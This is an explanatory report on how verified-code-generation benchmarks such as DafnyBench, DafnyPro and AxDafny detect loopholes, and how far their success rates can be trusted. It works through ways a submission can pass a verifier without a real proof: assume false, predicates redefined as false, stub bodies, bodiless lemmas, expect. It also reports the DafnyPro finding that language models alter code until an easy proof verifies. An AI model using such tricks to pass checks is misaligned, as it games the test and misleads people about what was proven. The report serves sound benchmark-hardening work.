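# Rules against loopholes in benchmarks for verified code generation, and how far their success rates can be trusted

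## What a program verifier checks and what it takes on trust

In verified code generation, a language model writes a computer program together with a proof that the program does what a formal statement requires. A program verifier then tries to prove that the program satisfies the statement for every permitted input, and accepts or rejects the result. Several research groups have built benchmarks for verified code generation, most of them in the languages Dafny, Verus, F* and Lean. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and its headline result is the share of tasks on which the verifier accepts the model's answer.

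A proof covers all inputs while ordinary tests try only a few, so the share of tasks that pass a verifier looks more reliable than a test score. But each language used in these benchmarks has features that let an author state something without proving it, and a language model can use them as easily as a person can. It can also replace the requirement or the program with an easier one. Benchmarks therefore have rules about what a submission may contain, and a *checker*, separate from the verifier, that looks for violations. An *invalid pass* is a submission that the benchmark counts as a success even though it breaks the rules or proves something other than what the task required.

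### Specifications and how the four languages check them

A *specification* is the formal statement of what a program must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which say what the program may assume of its input, and postconditions, which say what must hold of the result. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and its keywords for the two are `requires` and `ensures`. Here is a method that returns the larger of two integers:

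```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

`Max` accepts any two integers, so it has no `requires` line. To check it, the Dafny tool turns the body and the postcondition into a logical formula: if either a ≥ b and m = a, or a < b and m = b, then m ≥ a and m ≥ b. The tool passes this formula to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that searches for values that would make such a formula false. No such values exist, and verification succeeds.

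Dafny checks each method separately. When one method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's specification and ignores its body, as the Dafny reference manual explains. This lets people verify a large program piece by piece, but it also means that a false specification, once accepted, can support false conclusions in every method that relies on it.

Verus does similar work for Rust, a language for operating systems, storage and other low-level software. Programmers write the preconditions and postconditions in Rust syntax, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). The proofs tend to be harder than in Dafny. A Verus proof must deal with overflow, which happens when a number doesn't fit in the machine's fixed-size integer, while Dafny's integers have no upper limit. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives this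 as one likely reason why models do worse in Verus.

In F*, specifications are written in the types. The type `x:int{x >= 0}` contains only non-negative integers, so a function with that return type has the postcondition that its result is non-negative. F* sends most of the resulting proof obligations to the solver Z3. When Z3 finds a formula valid, F* accepts it without producing a separate proof that another tool could check. *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, a chapter of the language's official book, states that F* relies on the correctness of Z3 and of its own translation into the solver's logic. Even a proof that uses no shortcuts therefore depends on some software that nobody has proved correct.

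Unlike Dafny and Verus, Lean is an interactive theorem prover. The author builds a proof from steps called tactics, and a small core program, the kernel, rechecks the finished proof. Dafny and Verus mix code and proof inside one function body, but in Lean, as Bursuc and colleagues describe it, the program is a definition and the specification is a separate theorem about that definition, with its own proof.

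### Loop invariants and assertions

The `Max` method needs no help from its author. Loops generally do, because a loop can run any number of times and the verifier cannot go through the rounds one by one. Consider a method that counts up to n:

```dafny
method CountTo(n: int) returns (i: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures i == n
{
  i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
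}
```

The line that starts with `invariant` is a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins and again after each round. Dafny proves two things about it. On entry, i is 0 and the precondition gives 0 ≤ n, so i ≤ n holds. For a single round, Dafny assumes i ≤ n and the loop condition i < n, and shows that i + 1 ≤ n. Once the loop has ended, its condition must be false, so i ≥ n. Together with the invariant this gives i = n, which is the postcondition. Without the invariant the verifier would have only i ≥ n at the end, and it would reject a perfectly correct method. (Dafny also has to prove that the loop stops. Here it guesses unaided that n − i shrinks every round.)

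An assertion, written `assert P`, is an intermediate claim that Dafny must prove at that point in the program and can then use in what follows. In this report, a *hint* is a loop invariant or assertion that helps the verifier find a proof without changing the program's behaviour. A wrong hint doesn't make verification unsound, because the verifier must prove the hint too.

How common invariants are depends on the kind of program. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* counted Verus features in several collections. Invariants appeared in 78.5% of the programs in AlphaVerus, a set of small programs translated from Dafny, but in fewer than 10% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, which come from real Rust systems.

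### How a false postcondition can verify

Suppose a model submits a lazy version of `Max`, whose whole body is `m := a;`. The solver now has to show that m = a implies m ≥ a and m ≥ b. With a = 0 and b = 1 this is false, and Dafny reports that the postcondition might not hold. Now add one line:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  m := a;
  assume false;
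}
```

This version verifies because `assume P` lets the verifier use P as a fact without proof. The formula becomes "if m = a and false, then m ≥ a and m ≥ b". An implication fails only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Here the first part is always false, so the implication holds whatever follows "then". The method would pass even if the postcondition were `m != m`. This is the logical principle that anything follows from a contradiction, and the Dafny manual describes `assume false` as disabling all verification after it.

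Dafny warns about an `assume` statement, but an author can suppress the warning by writing `assume {:axiom} false`, because the attribute `{:axiom}` marks the assumption as deliberate. A submission also doesn't need to assume a contradiction, since `assume m >= b` is enough for the lazy `Max` and looks much more like an ordinary proof step. An author can even get the effect of `assume false` without the word `assume`, by declaring a lemma (a statement with a proof that other methods may use) with the postcondition `false` and no body, and then calling it. According to the manual, the verifier accepts a lemma without a body, although the compiler does not.

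### Trusted constructs

A *trusted construct* is a language feature that makes the verifier accept a statement or function without proof. The table lists the ones that matter most for benchmarks.

| Language | Construct | What it skips |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume P` | The proof of P |
| Dafny | `{:axiom}` on a function, method or lemma | The proof that the body meets the postcondition |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Every check on the function or method, including whether its conditions are well formed |
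| Dafny | `{:extern}` | The proof that code written outside Dafny meets its specification |
| Dafny | Lemma without a body | The proof of the lemma |
| Verus | `assume(P)` | The proof of P |
| Verus | `admit()` | Whatever remains to prove at that point, like `assume(false)` |
| Verus | `external_body` on an executable function | The check of the body against the specification |
| Verus | Axiom (a proof function with `external_body`) | The proof of the stated fact |
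| F* | `assume P` | The proof of P |
| F* | `admit()` | The proof that a result has the required type, whatever that type is |
| F* | `assume val` | The definition: only a name and a type remain |
| F* | Options such as `admit_smt_queries` and `lax` | The solver's proof of the queries that F* would otherwise send |
| Lean | `sorry` | Any missing proof or definition |
| Lean | `admit` | The rest of a tactic proof, like `sorry` |
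| Lean | `axiom` | The proof of the stated proposition |
| Lean | `unsafe` | Safety checks on a definition, such as the check that it terminates |
| Lean | `extern` | Any check that the foreign code behind a function matches its Lean definition |
| Lean | `native_decide` | The kernel's own evaluation of a claim, which compiled code performs instead |

These features carry different risks. In Lean, `sorry` can complete the proof of a false theorem. `unsafe` and `extern` mainly affect the program that runs, so a theorem about the Lean definition can be sound while the compiled program does something else. Verus has a comparable attribute, `external`, which makes the tool ignore an item. This usually assumes nothing by itself, because Verus reports an error when a verified function calls an `external` function. According to *Assumptions and trusted components*, a page of the official Verus guide,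 the assumption enters when a developer wraps the call in a function marked `external_body` and writes a specification for the wrapper.

An assumption can also imply more than its author intended. In F*, a programmer can postpone the definition of a function f by writing `admit()` as its body. *Sliding admit verification style*, a page of the F* project's wiki, warns against this because the solver receives the same placeholder for every input, which makes it possible to prove that f gives the same result for all inputs. The page recommends `assume val` instead, which declares f and its type and leaves its values open.

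Trusted constructs have legitimate uses. A useful program has to read files, call the operating system or use libraries in another language, and the verifier cannot inspect that code. The Dafny manual describes an external random-number function that is specified to return a result below n. Dafny cannot prove that it does, so somebody has to vouch for it. Verus' guide notes that developers often cannot verify every line, and that correctness then depends on the assumptions as well as the verification. Developers also use assumptions temporarily, assuming a hard fact while they finish the rest of the proof and then coming back to prove it. Under the rule in F*'s book, such a proof is not done until it is free of `assume` and `admit`.

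A file from a real project may legitimately contain trusted constructs before a model edits it, so a benchmark that banned their keywords outright would fail every submission for that file. The checker has to distinguish the assumptions already in the task from those the model added.

### What the model may edit

The format of the task determines which changes count as a breach. In a *hint-completion task*, the model receives a program and its specification with some or all of the hints missing, and must supply them. It may add invariants and assertions, but it may not change the executable code or the *reference specification*, which the benchmark supplies and whose meaning must stay the same. Bursuc and colleagues call this kind of work verification, and their survey of benchmarks lists DafnyBench (782 Dafny tasks) and Verus-Bench (150 Verus tasks) under that heading.

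A *specification-to-code task* gives the model only the specification and the definitions it refers to. The model writes the program, the hints and any auxiliary functions or lemmas. Bursuc and colleagues coined the word "vericoding" for this. The model has much more freedom than in a hint-completion task, because any program that meets the specification is acceptable. If its proof fails, it can switch to an algorithm that is easier to prove correct, which would break the rules of a hint-completion task. The model still may not change the reference specification, which matters more here because there is no given program to show what the specification's author intended.

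In the remaining format, the model writes the specification too. VerifyThisBench, for example, gives the model a description in ordinary language and asks for a specification, program and proof. Nothing in the file is fixed, so the verifier can establish only that the program meets the specification the model chose. Whether that specification matches the task is a matter of judgment. The F* chapter *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, on using AI agents to write proofs, says that one still has to check carefully that what is proven matches what is intended.

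The `Max` method above shows how easily that check goes wrong. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least as large as a and b, so a program that returns the larger number plus one satisfies it. This is a *weak specification*, meaning one that a wrong or trivial program can satisfy. F*'s book specifies its own `max` function fully by also requiring the result to equal one of the two inputs. Weak specifications are a danger in every format, since people write them too, but a model that chooses its own specification can make the proof easier by choosing a weak one.

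### How a benchmark enforces its rules

The simplest checker searches a submission's text for forbidden words. A benchmark's *denylist* is the list of trusted constructs it forbids. DafnyBench's denylist has two entries, `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. Text search is quick to write and works on files that do not parse, but the same construct can be written in many ways. Under the rules in the Dafny manual, extra spaces or a comment can separate words, so a search for the exact string `assume false` misses both `assume  false` with two spaces and `assume/**/false`. It also misses `assume 1 > 2`, which is just as contradictory. The development version of Dafny has a new attribute notation, in which `@Verify(false)` replaces `{:verify false}`. A broader search for the word `assume` catches more but also raises false alarms, for example when a model writes the word in a comment.

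A more careful method compares parsed programs. The checker converts the original file and the submission into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code without its spacing and comments. It then removes the hints from both trees and tests whether the rest is identical. In a hint-completion task, this exposes a weakened postcondition or an altered line of code. It works less well for specification-to-code tasks, where there is no original program and only the specifications can be compared. If the checker strips every `assume` along with the assertions, it will also miss any assumptions the model added.

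Template insertion, which Bursuc and colleagues use, avoids the comparison. The benchmark keeps the file, the model returns only the text for marked gaps, and the checker pastes that text in. Because the model never outputs the reference specification, it can't edit it directly. The inserted text may still contain a trusted construct, so the benchmark has to search the text for one or combine the template with another check.

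The last method is to use the verifier itself to report or reject assumptions. Because the tool has already parsed the program, odd spacing and alternative spellings do not matter. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including the one behind `sorry`, even when the `sorry` is several lemmas away. F*'s `--report_assumes error` option can turn any `assume` or `admit` into an error, according to F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*. Dafny's older command line includes `/noCheating:1`, which treats all assumptions as assertions, according to the manual page on linuxmanpag.es. With that setting, the `assume false` in the lazy `Max` becomes a claim to prove, and the method fails verification.

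Dafny also has a command for this purpose, `dafny audit`. Its report covers the Dafny constructs in the table and a few more, such as loops without a body and methods that may never terminate. The command ends with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, even when it finds something, so a benchmark script that checks only the exit code will miss every finding. The Dafny manual's list of audit findings also omits `expect` and `assert {:only}`. The verifier treats `expect P` exactly like `assume P`, while the compiled program tests P when it runs and halts if P is false. With the line `expect m >= b`, the lazy `Max` verifies but crashes whenever b is the larger number. `assert {:only}` is a debugging aid, and Dafny doesn't check the postconditions of a method that contains one, although it prints a warning.

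The verifier's settings matter as well as the program's text. F*'s *Pragmas (#set options, #reset options)* lists `admit_smt_queries` and `lax` among the options that an author can set inside a source file, so controlling only the command line does not rule them out. A model that runs the verifier itself as an agent can choose the command line too. The audit proposed for such agents in F*'s book therefore includes checking whether the agent called F* in the prescribed way. A separate check is whether the agent changed any of the given definitions or signatures. A list of assumptions cannot reveal such changes, because if a model replaces the postcondition of `Max` with `ensures true`, the proof is complete without any assumptions.

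## DafnyBench: restoring removed hints

DafnyBench is a collection of 782 hint-completion tasks in Dafny. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) presented it as the largest benchmark of its kind, comparing it with two earlier Dafny collections, Clover and dafny-synthesis, which had 66 and 153 programs. The models they tested are now old, but other groups still report scores on the same tasks, and some have kept the original rules for what counts as a success.

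### How the tasks came about

Most of the programs come from GitHub. Loughridge and colleagues collected the public Dafny files published there before the end of 2023, about 15,000, and cut them to about 5,000 by removing near-duplicates. They ran Dafny 4.3.0 on each remaining file and discarded the ones that did not verify, along with any that belonged to Clover. From the remaining 1,112 files, they dropped those without an `ensures` clause and those without assertions or invariants, which left 556. They then added 62 textbook programs from Clover and 164 programs from dafny-synthesis, a set of Python exercises that GPT-4 had translated into Dafny.

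DafnyBench turns a program into a task by deleting its hints (the `assert` and `invariant` lines) and keeping everything else. It doesn't mark where the hints were, because marks would make the task easier than real verification work. The model has to return the complete program with hints restored, so it can also alter the code, the specification and any definitions that the specification uses. Such definitions are common, since the average program has about two methods, one function and 1.4 lemmas.

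Each model had up to ten attempts at each file. After a failed attempt, it received Dafny's error message and tried again, and the first success ended the task.

### The success conditions and the prompt

An answer counts as a success only if Dafny verifies the returned program, the program keeps all the original `requires` and `ensures` statements, and the model has not used `{:verify false}` or `assume false`. Loughridge and colleagues chose not to fully implement Clover's stricter scheme, which tests whether the code, its description in ordinary language and its annotations all agree. They noted that the scheme's comparison with ordinary language was still weak.

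An appendix to the DafnyBench paper illustrates the conditions with four versions of a binary search. The version with correct hints passes, and the version with no hints fails. The other two contain `assume false` and `{:verify false}` respectively, and the benchmark counts both as failures. Dafny's closing message is "3 verified, 0 errors" for both the version with correct hints and the one with `assume false`, so a benchmark that relied on that message alone would accept both.

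The prompt is stricter than the success conditions about changes to the given program. Under the prompt, the model must use exactly the same signature, preconditions and postconditions, and must follow the instruction "Do not ever modify the given lines." That instruction also covers the executable code and helper functions, whereas the success conditions protect only the `requires` and `ensures` statements. A model can therefore disobey the prompt and still meet all three conditions. However, the prompt does not ban assumptions, and a model can add an `assume` on a new line without modifying any given line.

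### A binary search with an impossible precondition

The binary search in the appendix looks for a number x in an array a. Its precondition is `requires sorted(a)`, where `sorted` is a function defined at the top of the file. In the original, `sorted(a)` is true when no element is larger than a later one. The postconditions require that the element at the returned index equals x if that index lies inside the array, and that x does not occur in the array if the index is −1.

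The method uses two variables, `low` and `high`, to mark the part of the array still to search. In each iteration, it compares x with the middle element of that part and discards the half that cannot contain x. Without hints, Dafny cannot establish anything useful about `low` and `high` once the loop starts. It therefore reports that the middle index might fall outside the array, and that it cannot prove the postcondition when the method returns −1.

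Two invariants repair this. The first, `0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length`, keeps the middle index inside the array. The second is that x does not occur to the left of `low` or to the right of `high`. This one depends on the precondition that the array is sorted. If the middle element is smaller than x, then so is everything before it, and the method can safely discard that part. When the loop ends, `low` is greater than `high`, so the two discarded parts cover the whole array and x is nowhere in it.

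A model that cannot find these invariants has an easier option. It can leave the method alone and change the function above it:

```dafny
function sorted(a: array<int>) : bool
  reads a
{
  false
}

method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
  requires sorted(a)
  // both postconditions as before
{
  // the original code, without any hints
}
```

The text `requires sorted(a)` is unchanged, but the precondition now means `false`. Dafny assumes the precondition holds when it checks the method, so every check in the method succeeds, including the one on the array index, as if the body began with `assume false`. The proof is vacuous because it covers only arrays that satisfy `sorted`, and no array does.

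This version meets all three conditions as Loughridge and colleagues state them: Dafny verifies it, the `requires` and `ensures` statements are intact, and neither forbidden phrase appears. Comparing the statements word for word cannot detect the change because a specification's meaning depends on the definitions it mentions, so a checker has to compare those definitions too.

The trick would fail in a file where another method calls `BinarySearch`. Dafny requires the caller to prove `sorted(a)`, which is now impossible, so the caller would not verify. The file in the appendix has no caller. If the predicate appeared in a postcondition, a model would instead redefine it as `true`, so that there is nothing left to prove.

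Later versions of Dafny can detect this kind of proof. The Dafny project's 2023 post on proof dependencies announced features for version 4.4 that track which parts of a program a proof needed and can point out contradictory specifications. The proof above needs only the precondition, not the method's body. Loughridge and colleagues filtered their files with the earlier version 4.3.0, and their success conditions include no such test. A benchmark that added one would have to allow for legitimate proofs by contradiction, which also derive `false` from their assumptions.

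### Other edits that meet the conditions

Changing the executable code can be even simpler. The two postconditions of `BinarySearch` constrain the result only when it is an index inside the array or −1. A model could therefore replace the whole body with `return -2;`, and Dafny would verify the method even though it no longer searches the array. This weak specification would do no harm in a hint-completion task if the code stayed fixed, but it becomes a loophole when the checker protects the specification and not the code.

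The table compares several edits to the binary-search file. Dafny accepts the file after each of them.

| Edit | Breaks a stated success condition? | Modifies a given line? |
|---|---|---|
| Add `assume false;` to the body | Yes | No |
| Add `{:verify false}` to the method | Yes | Yes |
| Redefine `sorted` as `false` | No | Yes |
| Replace the body with `return -2;` | No | Yes |
| Add `assume 1 > 2;` to the body | No | No |
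| Add `assume {:axiom} false;` to the body | Depends on how the checker searches | No |
| Add a lemma marked `{:axiom}` that ensures `false`, and call it | No | No |

The middle column follows the paper's wording, which names two forbidden phrases and gives no rule for matching variants of them. The evaluation code may be stricter or looser than the paper's description. It is in the `eval` directory of the public repository, according to the dataset's README on Hugging Face. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) write in *DafnyPro* that the benchmark's checks are ad hoc and miss corner cases, so some altered code may pass.

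Loughridge and colleagues do not report how many answers their checks rejected or whether anyone read a sample of the accepted ones, so it is unknown how often any of this happened in 2024.

Banning every `assume` would close several of the loopholes in the table, but some of the original programs already contain assumptions. One program in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset writes out by hand the steps a verifier uses to check a loop. It gives the variables arbitrary values, assumes that the invariant holds, runs the loop body once, asserts that the invariant holds again, and ends that branch with `assume (false)`. Another program, for gradient descent with added noise, picks an arbitrary real number and assumes that it is not negative. The procedure for making tasks removes only assertions and invariants, so these assumptions should remain in the file the model receives.

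A search for the exact text `assume false` does not match `assume (false)`, so it would accept this program, but it would also accept an answer in which a model had added `assume (false)` elsewhere. A search that ignored the brackets would reject every answer that followed the prompt's instruction to keep the given lines.

### The 2024 scores

Some programs need no hints at all. Loughridge and colleagues found that Dafny verified 26.9% of the tasks with no model involved, so a model could reach that score by returning each file as it came. (Their counts for the three sources, 113, 23 and 72, add up to 208 files, or 26.6%. They do not explain the small difference.)

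Claude 3 Opus did best, at 67.8%. GPT-4 Turbo reached 59.8%, GPT-4o 59.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 44.0%. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, reached 28.0%, barely more than using no model. It could copy programs that already verified, but it failed to add useful hints to the others.

The overall success rates are higher because 26.9% of the files verify without any hints. If Claude 3 Opus passed all of those, its 67.8% overall rate means it solved about 56% of the files that did need hints ((67.8 − 26.9) / (100 − 26.9)). Nearly all invalid passes would also be among the files that needed hints, since a model can pass the others without cheating.

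The best models solved about 54% of tasks on the first attempt and levelled off near 65% after about five attempts. Loughridge and colleagues concluded that the models either made poor use of Dafny's error messages or struggled with the underlying task. Success rates fell with longer programs and more missing hint text. The paper gives a margin of 1.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, which matches one standard error for a sample of 782. This margin covers chance variation between tasks but does not account for answers that passed the checks without proving the original program.

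### The 2025 re-run

Bursuc and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models. They built a separate template and checker for their own specification-to-code tasks, but kept the original DafnyBench prompts and evaluation metric here, so the gaps in the success conditions also apply to the new scores.

Claude Opus 4.1 reached 89.2%. If the same assumption about files that need no hints holds, it solved about 85% of the tasks that required some. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 85.2% and Grok Code 82.1%, also on all 782 tasks. The other four models ran on fewer tasks, which Bursuc and colleagues describe as random subsets: GLM-4.5 scored 81.6% on 278 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.3% on 437, DeepSeek V3.1 73.8% on 621 and GPT-5 72.0% on 768.

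The set-up was close to the original. Models again had ten attempts, but Bursuc and colleagues roughly doubled the limit on answer length because newer models write out more reasoning first. When an answer hit the limit, they retried that attempt up to three times and recorded a failure if no retry worked. They attribute GPT-5's low score to these failures, so its 72.0% partly measures how often it hit the limit. They also used Dafny 4.11.0, a much later version than the 4.3.0 used in 2024.

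Together the seven models solved 96.8% of the tasks (96% in the abstract). This union score counts a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The abstract compares it with the 68% of 2024 to show progress, but the 68% is a single model's score. The like-for-like change, between single models, is from 67.8% to 89.2%, about 21 points. Loughridge and colleagues published no union score for their five models, so these papers don't show how much the union score has changed.

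A union score is also more vulnerable than a single model's score to a checker that misses forbidden edits. With seven models and ten attempts each, a task can receive up to 70 answers, and one with an undetected edit is enough to mark the task as solved. Wrongly rejected valid answers do little to offset this, because the same task usually has other valid answers.

Newer models may also have been trained on the answers. Loughridge and colleagues warned in 2024 that training data might include the GitHub files, and since then the original programs, hints included, have been available in the benchmark's own repository. A model that reproduces memorized invariants submits a valid proof and breaks no rule, but part of the rise in success rates since 2024 could come from memorization.

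### Later scores and the checks behind them

*ATLAS* (2025) describes a system that generates verified Dafny programs as training data. It reports that a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, fine-tuned on such data, solved 55.8% of DafnyBench on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% for Claude 3 Opus. With five attempts, the smaller model's success rate rose only to 56.9%.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score for a single system: 725 of the 782 tasks, or 92.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system, also called AxDafny, lets a model revise its answer up to 20 times and keeps notes on what earlier attempts got wrong. With GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting, it solved 88.9%.

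Breen and colleagues state that they followed the original evaluation protocol. Their summary of it is slightly broader than the 2024 wording, since they exclude "vacuous proofs such as" `assume false` and `{:verify false}`, where the original conditions name only those two. AxDafny also applies checks of its own before it accepts an answer:

- It extracts the `requires` and `ensures` clauses from both files and rejects the answer if any original clause is missing.
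- It searches the text for `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}`, `assume` and `{:extern}`.
- It runs Dafny on the file.
- It asks a second language model to look for cheating that the other checks miss, and the example Breen and colleagues give is a predicate rewritten to be trivially true.

These checks would stop most of the edits in the table above. The text search catches `assume 1 > 2` and the lemma marked `{:axiom}`, and the reviewing model may detect that `sorted` now means `false`. But the search misses lemmas without a body and `expect`, which the verifier treats like `assume`. The clause comparison allows additions so that the model can specify new helper methods. As described, it would also allow an extra `requires false` on the original method, because every original clause is still present. None of the fixed rules compares the executable code, so only the reviewing model could catch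 `return -2;`.

The table sets the main results beside the checks that produced them.

| Source | System | Score | Attempts | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loughridge and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 10 | The three original conditions |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | 89.2% | 10, plus retries for long answers | The original metric |
| Bursuc and colleagues | Union of seven models | 96.8% | Up to 10 per model, plus retries | The original metric |
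| Banerjee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DafnyPro | 86.2% | 10 | Comparison of the parsed code |
| Breen and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro with AxDafny | 92.7% | Up to 20 | The original protocol, after AxDafny's own checks |

Breen and colleagues present AxDafny's result as 6.5 points better than DafnyPro's. They point out that DafnyPro used a library of hand-written proof hints, which AxDafny lacks. But the two systems also faced different checks, and DafnyPro's rejects any change to the code. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of the 782 task files did not compile as distributed. This matters for any score above about 91%, the share of files that did compile.

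The single-attempt results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 at the medium setting solved 54.6% of the tasks in one attempt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68.5%. GPT-5.5 is probably better at writing invariants than a model from early 2024, yet its score is almost the same as that of Claude 3 Opus two years earlier. The prompts may have suited the models differently, or the 2024 check may have accepted answers that a later one would reject. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but running one checker on the saved answers from both experiments would show whether the second is correct.

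## DafnyPro: comparing parsed programs to catch altered code

In January 2026 Banerjee and colleagues argued that language models exploit the main gap in DafnyBench's success conditions, which do not protect the executable code from changes. When a proof is hard, a model sometimes alters the program until an easy proof works, and DafnyBench's "ad hoc checkers" do not reliably detect this. Their system, DafnyPro, combines a stricter checker, which affects what counts as a success, with two techniques for finding proofs, which affect the number of successes.

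### A proof about a different loop

The example they give is a loop that moves the elements of an array X that are no larger than p towards the front. In outline, the given code is:

```dafny
b := a + 1;      // the model changed this line to b := a
while b < n
{
  if X[b] <= p {
    // swap X[a] and X[b]
    a := a + 1;
  }
  b := b + 1;
}
```

The original author's slightly awkward invariants for this loop require that 0 ≤ a < b ≤ n + 1, and that b equals n + 1 only if a equals n. They cover the case where a is already n before the loop, so b starts at n + 1 and the loop never runs. The simpler invariant `a <= b <= n` is false in that case, so Dafny would reject it.

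The model wrote the simpler invariant anyway and changed the first line to `b := a`. Now b starts no higher than n, and each iteration preserves the invariant because the loop runs only while b < n and a never grows by more than b does.

But the new loop starts one element earlier. Suppose X is [1, 5], p is 3, n is 2 and a is 0. The original loop processes only the 5 and finishes with a = 0. The altered loop also processes the 1 and finishes with a = 1. The two loops rearrange the array in the same way if X[a] is larger than p at the start, so the change might be harmless inside the full method, which the paper does not print. Even so, Dafny has checked only the altered loop, so it is still unknown whether the original meets its specification.

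This differs from cheating with `assume false`, because every step of the proof is valid. Neither a search for trusted constructs nor `dafny audit` would find anything. The specification is also intact, so the answer meets DafnyBench's three conditions as stated. Banerjee and colleagues do not name the model that produced it or report running DafnyBench's own script on it.

### The comparison step by step

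DafnyPro, like DafnyBench, asks the model for the whole file. According to Banerjee and colleagues, it is difficult to request the hints alone when a program has several loops or nested ones, because each hint needs a precise location. DafnyPro therefore keeps the whole-file format and checks for changes afterwards:

1. Dafny's parser reads the model's answer.
2. The diff-checker finds the added annotations, such as invariants and assertions, and removes them.
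3. It compares what remains with the base program, which includes the specification.
4. If the two are not identical, DafnyPro discards the answer without running the verifier.

In the example, removing the invariant leaves `b := a` where the base program has `b := a + 1`, so the answer fails. The same comparison should also reject the redefined `sorted` and the `return -2;` body from the binary-search example, as well as an added `requires false`.

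The rule rejects some legitimate answers. For example, rewriting `a + 1` as `1 + a` changes the parsed program but not what it computes. Read literally, the rule also excludes new helper lemmas, which are a normal part of proof work. Breen and colleagues tested how much such lemmas help their own system, AxDafny. With GPT-5.5 at the medium setting, it solved 88.9% of DafnyBench under the standard rules and 92.0% when it could add lemmas.

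In DafnyPro's published pseudocode, when the diff-checker rejects an answer, the program returns to the start of the loop and skips the line that counts attempts. Under this pseudocode, a model could alter the code any number of times and still have its full ten attempts. The rejected answer also isn't added to the history given to the model, so the model would get no feedback on what it did wrong. The real implementation may differ, but if it works this way, ten attempts in DafnyPro allow more tries than ten in DafnyBench.

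### Does an added `assume` count as an annotation?

Banerjee and colleagues claim that the diff-checker guarantees soundness, but whether it does depends on which statements it removes before the comparison. If the checker treats `assume false` as program code, the comparison fails and DafnyPro rejects the answer. If it treats `assume false` as an annotation and removes it, the remaining program matches the base, the verifier accepts the file, and the result is an invalid pass.

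The paper doesn't settle this, because it gives invariants, assertions and ranking functions as examples of annotations but never mentions `assume`. DafnyPro may also apply DafnyBench's narrow ban on `assume false`, since Breen and colleagues list DafnyPro's score among results under the original protocol. However, Banerjee and colleagues don't describe such a step.

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, also leaves open whether assumptions are allowed. It reuses the checker under the name `noDiff` and defines it as a test that two programs are syntactically equivalent, "ignoring annotations". An answer earns credit if it parses, passes `noDiff` and verifies, with no separate condition against assumptions.

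Two other constructs raise the same problem. One is `assert {:only}`, the debugging aid that stops Dafny from checking a method's postconditions. A checker that strips all assertions would strip this one too, and the file would pass unless DafnyPro treats Dafny's warning as a failure. The other is `decreases *`. A `decreases` clause normally gives a ranking function, a quantity that shrinks with each round of a loop and so shows that the loop ends, but `*` tells Dafny not to require termination. If the checker strips every `decreases` clause, a model could use `decreases *` to skip the termination proof. A short denylist applied after the comparison would close all of these gaps.

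### The 70 broken task files

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the 70 task files do not compile because of how DafnyBench removed the hints, and that the original programs were fine. *Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (2025) supports this, since 776 of the original programs passed verification in its tests.

Their example is a method that adds one to every odd element of an array. One of its invariants ran over three lines, and DafnyBench's removal script deleted only the first, which contained the word `invariant`. The leftover `if … then … else` expression sat between the loop's condition and its body, where Dafny cannot parse it. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 files by using the diff-checker to strip the hints from the original programs again.

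A broken file can still be solvable under DafnyBench's rules. In this example, a model can restore the missing first line without changing any given line, and the leftover text shows most of the invariant. This may explain how AxDafny solved 725 tasks when only 712 files compile. If Breen and colleagues used the files as distributed, AxDafny must have solved at least 13 broken files.

Repairing the files raised DafnyPro's score by 3.58 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.96 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 28 and 31 programs. Both gains are less than half of the 70 repaired programs, although DafnyPro solves about 86% of the benchmark overall. The repaired programs may be harder than average, or the models may have solved some of them before the repair.

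### Where the higher score comes from

Banerjee and colleagues gave both Claude models ten attempts per program, using Dafny 4.11.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet verified 86.18% of DafnyBench and Claude 3.7 Sonnet verified 85.67%, a difference of about four programs. Both models scored between 94% and 100% on three easier collections (Clover, MBPP-Dafny and HumanEval-Dafny).

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
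|---|---|---|
| Gain from repaired files | 3.58 points | 3.96 points |
| Gain from pruning | 3.19 points | 3.06 points |
| Gain from proof strategies | 9.97 points | 10.86 points |
| Effect of the diff-checker's rejections | Not reported | Not reported |
| Full system on DafnyBench | 86.18% | 85.67% |

Pruning removes invariants that a proof does not need. In one example, a model added an invariant stating that a variable p has its final value by the time the loop ends, but the program sets that value only after the loop. Dafny could not prove the invariant and rejected the whole file. DafnyPro deletes such an invariant and runs the verifier again. Deleting it cannot make an incorrect program pass, because the verifier must still prove the postcondition from the remaining invariants.

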